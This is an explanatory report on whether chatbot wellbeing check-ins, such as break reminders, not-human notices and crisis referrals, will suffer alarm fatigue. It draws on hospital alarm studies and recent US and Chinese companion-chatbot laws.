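# Whether wellbeing check-ins from chatbots will suffer alarm fatigue

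## What are wellbeing check-ins and alarm fatigue?

A wellbeing check-in is a message a chatbot sends, at the start of a conversation or partway through, to ask about or protect the user's mental state. The chatbot may suggest a break, remind the user that it is a machine, ask how they are feeling, or offer a helpline. Lawmakers, clinicians and AI companies have all proposed such messages. Hospitals have long dealt with a related problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive too many alerts stop responding to them, including the ones that matter. Chatbot check-ins could plausibly have the same effect on users.

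One example of a wellbeing check-in is the ChatGPT break reminder that OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). During a long conversation, the user sees a box headed "Just checking in", with the message "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI had not announced how often the reminders would appear, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*.

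The user probably reads the first such box, but the effect of the tenth or the hundredth is much less clear. In *Popups for "can you take a break"*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, randyjmontana complained of "my 100th popup in the last 4 hours". That would be about one every two and a half minutes, each appearing on return to the chat from a PDF or a slide deck. Mark G., who answered the post, thought the number was excessive and possibly unintended, and knew of no documented setting to turn the boxes off. This was probably a bug, and "100th" was probably a round number typed in irritation. But randyjmontana understood why OpenAI might want to discourage excessive screen time and still wanted the boxes gone.

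### Four kinds of message

The box is a suggestion to take a break. Vice's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check* called it a wellness check, but its only question is about time. Break suggestions, reminders that the chatbot is not human, questions about the user's mental state and crisis messages are often grouped together, although they serve different purposes.

Check-ins also differ in what prompts them. A chatbot sends a timed check-in on a schedule or after a set length of use, whatever the user has said. It sends a triggered check-in when software called a detector finds signs of distress in what the user wrote or did.

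Some lawmakers want chatbots to repeat that they are not human, to keep users from growing too attached. These reminders are usually timed. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York State Assembly member Alex Bores argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it as a human with emotions, and that a reminder interrupts that process. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, doubts that the reminders work. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said that people who feel connected to a chatbot already know it is not human and form strong attachments regardless. A reminder could even sadden someone who has nobody else to talk to. If people become attached despite knowing that a chatbot is not human, the reminders would fail to prevent attachment even before users grew tired of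 them.

Break suggestions concern the user's time. OpenAI presented its reminders, which are timed by session length, as a way to keep users in control of their time, and listed its work on detecting distress separately. It is not obvious what counts as success. A user who closes the window has taken the suggestion, but a user who pauses, decides the work is worth another hour and carries on is also in control of their time.

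Laws sometimes combine break suggestions with reminders that the chatbot is not human. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), puts both in a single timed notice for minors. In New York, the governor's announcement, as carried in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the not-human notice under the words "Interrupt extended use". But the statute itself, in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), only requires the notice to state that the user is not communicating with a human, so a company could comply without ever mentioning a break.

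A question about the user's mental state is more demanding, since it needs an answer. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. In its regular sessions, the chatbot asks how the user has been for the last two days. It later asks for a stress rating from 0 to 5 and offers a short stress-relief exercise if the rating is 2 or higher. The chatbot therefore asks on a schedule but offers help based on the user's answer. Fatigue in this design could appear as low ratings instead of ignored questions, because a user tired of the exercises can avoid them by typing "1". *Delusions by design?*, a perspective piece on AI and psychosis, proposes a more targeted version, "reflective check-ins" for people with psychotic disorders as one part of a personalised care plan.

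A crisis message is triggered by signs of suicidal thinking or another emergency, and offers a helpline or other urgent support to get the person to human help quickly. Bores compared the duty to send one to the mandatory reporting that the law already requires of some people. Crisis messages are the least controversial of the four kinds, since *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require some protocol for them. Yet they too overlap with the other kinds. Asked in Psychiatric Times (2025) how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user, the clinician Dr Whiteside wanted it to match its response to the urgency, steer people in greater distress more firmly towards human contact, and repeat every time that it is a machine.

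Mixing these messages matters because a user may lose far more by ignoring a crisis message than the hour or so lost by ignoring a break suggestion. A user who has already seen forty break suggestions may well ignore a crisis message that arrives in the same kind of box with the same kind of button. This is called carry-over, a loss of response to one kind of message caused by exposure to a similar kind.

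### Alarm fatigue and its three causes

Alarm fatigue is when people respond less to alerts because they receive many of them, especially uninformative ones. It is usually called alert fatigue when the alerts are on-screen messages, which are closer to a chatbot's check-ins. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that most hospital alerts are clinically unimportant, so staff are right to ignore them, but they then ignore the critical ones as well.

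Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many offered only a loose description or none at all. The paper's working definition describes repeated exposure leading to sensory overload and emotional strain, and then to "a gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness". This combines several causes, which it is better for designers of check-ins to separate because they need different fixes.

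Desensitization, also called habituation, is a weakening response to the same signal as it is repeated over time. People who move next to a railway line stop hearing the trains. Familiarity is enough to cause this, even when the signal is neither wrong nor excessive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) explains that, if this happens with alerts, an alert should work best when it is new and then steadily become less effective. The remedy is to retire old alerts or change how they look, though it is less clear how long a new look helps. A junior doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) thought that after twenty pop-ups in a day people stop paying attention, "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple".

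Overload is a fall in response caused by too many alerts competing for attention at once. The person might be willing to act on any one of them but lack the time or attention to sort the useful from the useless. Another of the doctors described getting up to ten alerts in a single encounter and finding it hard to tell which were worth stopping for. Pagers, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages added to the load. Overload also varies over time. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* reports interviews with intensive care nurses in which it shifted with staffing, the condition of the patients and the state of the nurses themselves. The remedy is to send fewer messages or to send them at better times. A redesigned pop-up would do little for the forum user juggling a PDF, a slide deck and a chat, because it would be one more thing to read.

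Another kind of alarm fatigue is learned distrust of an unreliable signal. After many false alarms, people conclude that the next one is probably false too and disregard it even when it is real. Michels and colleagues call this the "Crying Wolf" effect, and one of the Australian doctors referred to the same fable. Ancker and colleagues suggest this happens through probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so has proved useful. This kind of fatigue is a reasonable inference from experience, and fixing it requires alerts that are right more often, not a change of colour.

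Ancker and colleagues considered two causes, overload and desensitization, and counted false alarms as a source of overload. Their records from primary care clinics fitted overload better than desensitization. Separating false alarms from overload is still useful. Suppose a company deletes half of its check-ins at random. Users have half as many to deal with, so overload should ease. But the same proportion of the remaining check-ins will be false alarms, so a user who had learned to distrust them has no reason to change their mind.

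In practice the causes reinforce one another. Newton and colleagues found that low-value alerts worsened doctors' attitudes, which affected how they treated later alerts. Some doctors showed carry-over, becoming "suspicious of alerts in general". Most participants, though, described fatigue with particular types of alert rather than with all of them. That is mildly encouraging for crisis messages, provided that they look different from other messages.

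### What it means for an alert to be accurate

A detector can be accurate in more than one sense, which matters if accuracy is the remedy for distrust. In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, 20 of 1,000 chatbot users are in distress, and a detector decides who gets a check-in.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a check-in | 18 | 98 | 116 |
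| Gets none | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of users or messages with the condition, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people in distress whom the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people not in distress whom it does not flag, here 882 of 980, also 90%.

The detector looks worse to the people who receive its check-ins. In this case only 18 of the 116 check-ins, about one in six, went to somebody in distress. This share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. It is low because people who are fine far outnumber people in distress, so wrongly flagging even a tenth of them produces more false alarms than correct alerts. Learned distrust depends on this number because users don't see the detector's sensitivity or specificity, but they do know whether they were all right when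 it checked on them.

The detector's failure to flag two people involves a different kind of trust. Researchers who study warnings distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is staying at ease when it is silent. For a chatbot, compliance might mean calling the helpline, while reliance might mean a parent assuming that a teenager is fine because the chatbot has raised no concern. Improving one can damage the other, since a detector made less sensitive to avoid false alarms will usually miss more people.

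### Why dismissing an alert can be correct

The override rate is the share of alerts that the recipient dismisses without acting on them. Researchers often use it as a sign of fatigue because it is easy to count, but it can be high when nobody is fatigued. Suppose that all 98 people in the table who were not in distress dismiss the check-in, and all 18 who were in distress accept the help. The override rate is then 84%, although every dismissal is correct.

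Real data have the same problem. Ancker and colleagues point out that many overrides in medicine are appropriate because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks. They could not conclude that a lower override rate would mean fewer bad decisions. Newton and colleagues call override rates and response times insufficient on their own. Some of the doctors they interviewed dismissed an alert within moments but still found it useful because it had made them think. A quick click may mean that someone is fatigued, or that they recognised the alert and already knew the answer.

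It would be particularly hard to tell from clicks whether people consider ChatGPT's break reminder or dismiss it by reflex. In OpenAI's sample, neither button is labelled as ending the conversation. Anyone who carries on has to press "Keep chatting", even after thinking about it, while someone who takes the advice may simply close the window.

To show fatigue, researchers have to show that a message's effect shrinks as messages accumulate. The most direct tool is a micro-randomised trial, which decides at random, many times for each person, whether to send a prompt. For break reminders, the software would randomly show or withhold each reminder when it fell due, and researchers would compare how long people went on chatting in each case. If reminders shorten sessions by ten minutes in the first week and by ten minutes in the twentieth, there is no fatigue, however many people press "Keep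 chatting". If the effect disappears over that time, there probably is fatigue, and the next step is to test whether new wording, fewer reminders or better-targeted ones restore the effect.

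## Which check-ins are proposed, required or already in use?

OpenAI's safety researchers suggested a break reminder months before the company released one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, trace the idea to a study OpenAI ran with a team at MIT in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. To their surprise, ChatGPT's new humanlike voice made no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most.

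The safety researchers therefore proposed nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the reporters that some colleagues distrusted the study as too small and too loosely designed. The suggestion wasn't taken up until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The doubters had a point, at least about the nudge. A break should help if long sessions make people unhappy, but if unhappy people seek out long sessions, it may only take away something they relied on.

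At least one ordinary user wanted the same thing. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature Request*, asked for unobtrusive check-ins after extended use, switched on by default and perhaps customisable later. ChatGPT's reminder was on by default, but the forum user who got a hundred pop-ups had trouble finding a way to customise it.

### Proposals from researchers and clinicians

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa called for four safeguards in *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (2025), a one-page comment in Nature. Ben-Zion wants chatbots to keep reminding users that the chatbot is not human, flag language that suggests serious distress, and avoid romantic intimacy and conversations about suicide. Ben-Zion also wants companies to have clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human–AI interaction audit their systems. Only the reminder and the distress flag are check-ins.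 The reminder is much more likely to cause fatigue because every user would see it repeatedly, whereas most users would rarely set off the flag if it worked well.

Ben-Zion and colleagues later built a version of the flag. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a second language model that checks the exchange between a user and a companion chatbot for unhealthy emotional dynamics. Ordinary content filters tend to miss these because the messages contain nothing overtly forbidden. SHIELD writes a warning if it finds any and otherwise returns a code for "no intervention". It is an off-the-shelf model with a carefully written prompt, so a company could add it without retraining anything, though the paper describes the prompt as still simple.

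Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* reports a similar proposal for a "Good Samaritan AI", an independent system attached to chatbots that remember past conversations. It would point users to support or warn them about dangerous patterns in the conversation. Access to that memory could help it detect patterns that build over weeks and may not be visible in any one chat.

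The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, who proposed the "reflective check-ins" in *Delusions by design?*, give the user much more say. They examined 17 cases of psychosis linked to chatbots, all described in news articles. Under their proposal, as Sapatkin (2025) explains in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, a patient who has psychotic episodes would work with a clinical team to write a "digital safety plan" in advance. The plan could list the themes of earlier delusions and the early signs of a relapse, and allow the chatbot to "gently intervene" if they came back. Patients could also write themselves a message for the chatbot to show if that happened.

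This may be the proposed check-in least prone to fatigue, because the recipient has chosen both the occasion and the words. But it would reach very few people, because it needs a patient who knows they are at risk, a clinician who understands chatbots and a company willing to load the plan. It would also be hard to detect when the check-in is needed. Morrin and colleagues noticed that delusional content can build up too gradually to trigger safety mechanisms that would have caught a sudden change.

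Few proposals call for a chatbot to ask every user about their mental state at regular intervals. Morrin and colleagues recommend a routine question, but from clinicians, who would ask patients how much they use AI and in what way.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly chosen timed check-ins. New York, California and Hawaii already have companion-chatbot laws in force, and Tobey and colleagues count nine more states whose laws will take effect in 2027. More could follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. China's national rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

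New York's schedule covers users of every age. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. An earlier bill, also published by the Senate, prescribed the exact words. The notice would have stated, in bold capitals of at least sixteen-point type, that the companion was a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". Repeating the same sentence in the same type every three hours would probably desensitize users. The final law doesn't prescribe the wording, so companies can vary it.

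California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a statute also known as SB 243, requires companies to show a notice at least every three hours to users they know are minors. The notice tells them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The company has to provide it "by default", which seems to leave room for a setting that turns it off. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human, and the law sets no interval for repeating it.

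Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) closely resembles California's rule, but it also covers users whom the company has reason to believe are minors. It requires a reminder for "every three hours of interaction", whereas California's rule refers to continuing interactions. On one reading, Oregon's three hours can add up across separate sessions, so a teenager who chats for an hour a day would get a reminder every third day in Oregon but never in California.

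Washington requires the most frequent notices. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires chatbots to tell users they are not human at the start of the interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Mayer Brown (2026) gives the same intervals for the law as enacted. The law does not require chatbots to suggest a break. The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), which rates Washington's as the most prescriptive of the three West Coast laws and California's as the most limited.

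China's rules on humanlike AI, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated in full into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, question answering, work assistants or education. Under Article 18, a company must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must also remind them, by a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from an AI.

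Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards dependent users, but the relevant article of the rules puts it in a separate sentence that doesn't limit it to those users. The final rules also look slightly gentler than the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described the two-hour message as a prompt to take a break, whereas the final rules only require it to draw attention to the time.

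| Source of the check-in | Trigger | Interval | Wording | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Start of interaction, then time | Start notice at most daily; then at least every 3 hours | User is not communicating with a human | All users |
| California | Time | At least every 3 hours | Take a break; chatbot is not human | Known minors |
| Oregon (from January 2027) | Time | At least every 3 hours | Take a break; output is artificial | Known or likely minors |
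| Washington (from January 2027) | Start of interaction, then time | At least every 3 hours | Chatbot is not human | All users |
| Washington (from January 2027) | Start of interaction, then time | At least every hour | Chatbot is not human | Known minors; users of chatbots aimed at minors |
| China | Time | Every 2 hours | Watch the time spent | All users of human-like services |
| China | Signs of dependence | No schedule | Content comes from an AI | Users showing those signs |
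| All four US states | Suicidal statements or self-harm | No schedule | Referral to a crisis service | All users |
| ChatGPT | Long session | Not announced | "Is this a good time for a break?" | Users in long sessions |

For most people, the intervals matter less than the notice at the start. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot six times a day, for twenty minutes each time, never comes near two or three hours of continuous use, so no timed reminder is required. But New York requires the opening notice once a day, or 365 times a year. Washington's law has no daily limit and does not define an interaction. If each sitting counts as a new interaction, the same person would see the notice 2,190 times a year.

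The intervals start to matter in very long sessions. A sixteen-year-old who chats for four and a half hours straight would get one repeat notice in New York, California or Oregon, two under China's two-hour rule, and four in Washington. It is unclear whether the fourth adds anything. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, expects users to tune out such disclosures, and researchers quoted in UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* worry that they could hurt lonely users.

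All these American laws set a minimum frequency for notices, but none sets a maximum. The only provision that reduces the number is New York's once-a-day clause, which lets companies skip repeats of the opening notice. Companies also have an incentive to send too many. In California and Oregon, a user harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while sending twice as many notices as required breaks no rule. A company that doesn't want to maintain a separate version for each state could also adopt the strictest schedule everywhere, which would give teenagers across the country Washington's hourly notice.

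### When the first crisis message does not work

What the user writes triggers crisis messages, so their number depends on the detector rather than on time spent chatting. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a notice referring the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. California's law is similar. Washington's counts eating disorders as self-harm that the chatbot should look for. Oregon's calls for a working link to 988, with the option of a youth peer-support line for users under 25.

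Oregon's law also covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after getting the referral. The company has to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how its chatbot will provide "additional intervention". The law doesn't specify what that intervention must be, but it does rule out a protocol that only pastes the same phone number under every message, which is probably the quickest way to teach someone in crisis to skip the number. Tobey and colleagues point out that Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

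China's rules require a stronger response as the risk becomes more severe. When a user has extreme mood swings, the chatbot has to produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or is facing a major financial loss, the company has to step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration. This alert doesn't depend on the user's attention, because it goes to somebody else. But that person may develop alarm fatigue too, since a mother who has had three false alarms about her son could well take the fourth less seriously.

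### Why so few messages ask a question

None of the schedules in the table requires a chatbot to ask how the user is. The timed notices state a fact about the chatbot, mention the time or suggest a break. The crisis messages direct the user to help. China's calming content and Oregon's additional intervention could each include a question, but neither law requires one.

A user can ignore the notice "you are talking to an AI" without the company knowing. Users can also tire of questions, but companies can detect this more easily because the answers get shorter or stop.

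Some of the laws may even discourage check-ins. Oregon defines an AI companion partly by whether it asks "unprompted or unsolicited questions" about emotional topics, which fairly describes a wellbeing check-in. The definition has other parts, including remembering earlier sessions and keeping up a personal dialogue, so a spreadsheet assistant would not count as a companion just for asking one friendly question. But a company whose general-purpose chatbot already meets the other parts might decide that asking users how they feel isn't worth the legal risk.

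Washington's law creates a related problem for check-ins with minors. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as prompting a user to return for emotional support. This is presumably aimed at a chatbot that tells a lonely fourteen-year-old it misses them, but a message asking the same child if they are all right the morning after a bad night could look similar. A check-in during a conversation should be safer, because the user is already there.

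### What companies show now

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's break reminder in August 2025, it promised to keep adjusting when and how the reminder appeared. The larger changes came in 2026 and mostly concerned teenagers. In July, Priyadarshini (2026), in *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*, reported that OpenAI was adding break reminders for teenagers, along with age prediction and stronger parental controls. Age prediction lets OpenAI target teenagers without asking for identification, but it also creates a new source of irrelevant check-ins, because adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers may get the reminders too.

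ChatGPT for Teens was drawing criticism by August. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that child-safety experts said OpenAI had to prove it could be trusted before such products were given the benefit of the doubt.

OpenAI has also added a feature for people at risk of suicide, which lets users name someone they trust for ChatGPT to contact. It resembles China's emergency contact, except that the user has to set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warned that the setup could be a challenge for someone in crisis. Fatigue is a smaller concern for this feature than the difficulty of finding it. The design also depends on users setting it up while they are well, when they have least reason to look for it.

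Anthropic takes a more voluntary approach to breaks. In July 2026 it introduced a dashboard that shows people how they use its chatbot, Claude. *Anthropic's Reflection Beta Tracks Your Claude Habits* (Mitchell, 2026) compares the dashboard to a phone's weekly screen-time report. It can remind users to log off and help them decide what they want from a session before they start. *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard* (Bonifacic, 2026) recommends the break reminders. People who go to a dashboard for help with their habits have shown some interest in reminders, so they may tolerate more of them than people who get them unasked, though they may also need them least.

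Claude has a crisis banner, which Anthropic described in December 2025. A classifier (a small AI model) scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. If it finds them, the banner appears with ways to reach human support. Keeping the banner separate from the break reminders should make users who ignore the reminders less likely to ignore the banner too.

Companion services have used disclaimers for longer. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, once displayed the line "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" in small text. Subramanian cites it when discussing the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to one of the characters. A permanent line is like a timed check-in with no gap between reminders, and there is little reason to expect anyone to read it after the first day or so. Character.AI later announced a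 notice for users who had spent an hour in a session.

### What companies publish about the results

OpenAI's announcement included no figures on how many people dismiss the break reminder, or on whether those who see it take more breaks or feel better. No other large chatbot company appears to have published dismissal rates or outcomes for its check-ins. The companies could presumably count clicks on their own buttons easily, and OpenAI would need a measure like this to tune its reminders as it promised.

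New laws will make some figures public, but only for crisis messages. Washington requires companies to publish how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. Oregon requires a similar report by 31 December each year, and from July 2027 California will require companies to send one annually to its Office of Suicide Prevention.

These counts will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 50,000 referrals, up from 25,000 the year before, it may have twice as many users, or its detector may be catching more people in crisis or mistakenly flagging song lyrics. It may also be sending the same people the same message more often, which is when fatigue would set in. Subramanian notes that Washington's law does not require companies to publish their evaluation methods or how often their safeguards fail. California's law limits the annual report to the listed items, so a company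 that knew how many users had gone on to call the helpline would have to publish that number elsewhere.

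## Why do hospital staff ignore so many alerts?

Hospitals have tracked their alerts, and how staff respond to them, far more closely than chatbot companies have. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. About 15% of these made a sound, and the rest appeared as text on a screen. That came to 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

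Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the other signals the monitors had stored. If an alarm indicated that the heart had stopped while the blood pressure trace kept pulsing, for example, they counted it as false. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The positive predictive value was therefore about 11%, lower than the one in six for the hypothetical chatbot detector described earlier. They checked only six types of alarm, so the figure may not hold for the rest of the two and a half million.

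Even the correct alarms were often useless. The researchers confirmed that 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, were correct, but 93% of the episodes were too short to need treatment.

Some of the excess alarms came from the software, which could misread a pacemaker or a weak signal from one electrode even when other electrodes gave a clear signal. Staff also left alarm limits at settings that didn't suit the patient. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation, a long-lasting irregular heartbeat, repeatedly set off alarms for a condition staff already knew about. These alarms resemble a chatbot's repeated notice that it is not human, since the information is correct but the recipient already has it.

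Drew and colleagues also describe a patient whose death at a prestigious hospital drew press attention in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

### What nurses do after a run of useless alarms

A high false alarm rate gives staff a reason to stop responding. To find out whether they do, the paediatrician Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). They put up to six cameras in each patient's room and recorded 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward.

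The team counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done. This is a stricter test than accuracy. On the ward, 38.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition correctly described the child's state, but only 1.0% were actionable. In intensive care the figures were 75.6% and 12.9%. Even perfectly accurate monitors would therefore have left the ward's nurses with many alarms that required no action.

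The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
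|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, nurses generally became slower to respond. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest quarter of responses took nearly an hour or more. Averages could hide this kind of fatigue, in which people still answer many alerts promptly but leave others for a very long time.

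The study was small, with 27 intensive care alarms and 58 ward alarms in the bottom row, and the researchers couldn't adjust for differences between patients or nurses. The nurse may know that a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours is a healthy toddler who keeps kicking off a sensor, or may be busy with another patient. Bonafide and colleagues concluded only that the pattern was consistent with alarm fatigue. They also suspected that a nurse who had just rescued a child would respond faster to that child's next alarm, as you'd expect if nurses learn from how alarms turn out, but there were too few rescues to check.

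Their next study was larger but found even fewer useful alarms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports that they filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists several influences on response time, including how long the nurse had been working, how many patients they had and how ill the child was. The first two suggest overload, and the last suggests that nurses were choosing which alarms to answer.

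In the Dutch study *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) filmed the rooms of ten premature or sick newborns for nearly 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. This is less worrying than it sounds, because every critical alarm also went to the nurses' handheld devices and most ended within seconds. The median alarm for low blood oxygen lasted ten seconds.

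The nurses ignored most of the alarms, but they were still paying attention to them. They responded more often to alarms that lasted longer and to alarms for a slow heartbeat. They came faster for unstable babies and more slowly for those with chronic illnesses. In a questionnaire, most said that critical alarms were clinically relevant, and they did not feel they received more than they could handle.

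### How often doctors dismiss on-screen alerts

Chatbot check-ins look more like the alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Doctors dismiss most of these too. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which put the override rate for drug safety alerts at between 49% and 96%. The review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, which is some evidence against the idea that volume is to blame. But hospitals differ in software, patients and rules, and these differences could easily hide an effect of volume.

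Override rates have also risen over time. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) describe a study of two large medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. In another study, the rate rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, although the 2001 figure is based on only 105 alerts.

This drift may reflect worsening alerts rather than fatigue. Allergy records accumulate errors that are hard to remove. Légat and colleagues cite a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance although their skin tests were negative. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, staff recorded 20 as allergic again without a proper reason. Each such entry can produce false alerts for years. Many systems also warn about drugs that are only loosely related to the one in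 the record. Doctors often said they overrode an alert because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble.

Few researchers have checked whether the overrides were right. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* summarises one study that did, covering more than 157,000 alerts to 1,718 outpatient clinicians around Boston. The clinicians overrode 52% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. If that share held across all the overrides, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of the alerts, which is a serious failure rate but only about half the override rate.

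The Boston mistakes also don't seem to come from general weariness. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that drug interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Worn-out clinicians who dismissed everything would override all types of alert at a similar rate. These clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, in which case explaining it more clearly could help more than sending fewer alerts.

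Ray and colleagues looked for a standard measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review had a working definition, and it measured fatigue by the number of alerts. Under that definition, cutting alerts always reduces fatigue, even if staff pay no more attention to the ones that remain. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

### Too many reminders or too much repetition?

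Ancker and colleagues tried to separate overload from desensitization. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of clinics serving poorer patients in and around New York City. The records covered 112 physicians and nurse practitioners, about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The reminders recommended care such as a vaccination or a cholesterol test, usually when the clinician opened the patient's record. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so any further decline would have been very hard to measure.

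If overload causes fatigue, clinicians who get more reminders at once should accept a smaller share of them, and they did. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. This is a relative reduction, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so acceptance seemed to depend on how many reminders the clinician had to attend to during a visit, not on how busy they were over the year.

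Extra reminders may have produced this result without making clinicians any less willing to act. Suppose clinicians have time to act on a fixed number of reminders per visit. The median clinician got 3.2, and one more would lower the acceptance rate by 24% even if the clinician acted on just as many as before. That figure is within the study's margin of error, which runs from an 18% to a 40% fall. The extra reminders may therefore have been mostly wasted, though they could still do harm if a trivial reminder took the place of an important one.

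About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats. Those who had accepted it still overrode 51.9%, perhaps because they had already taken the recommended action.

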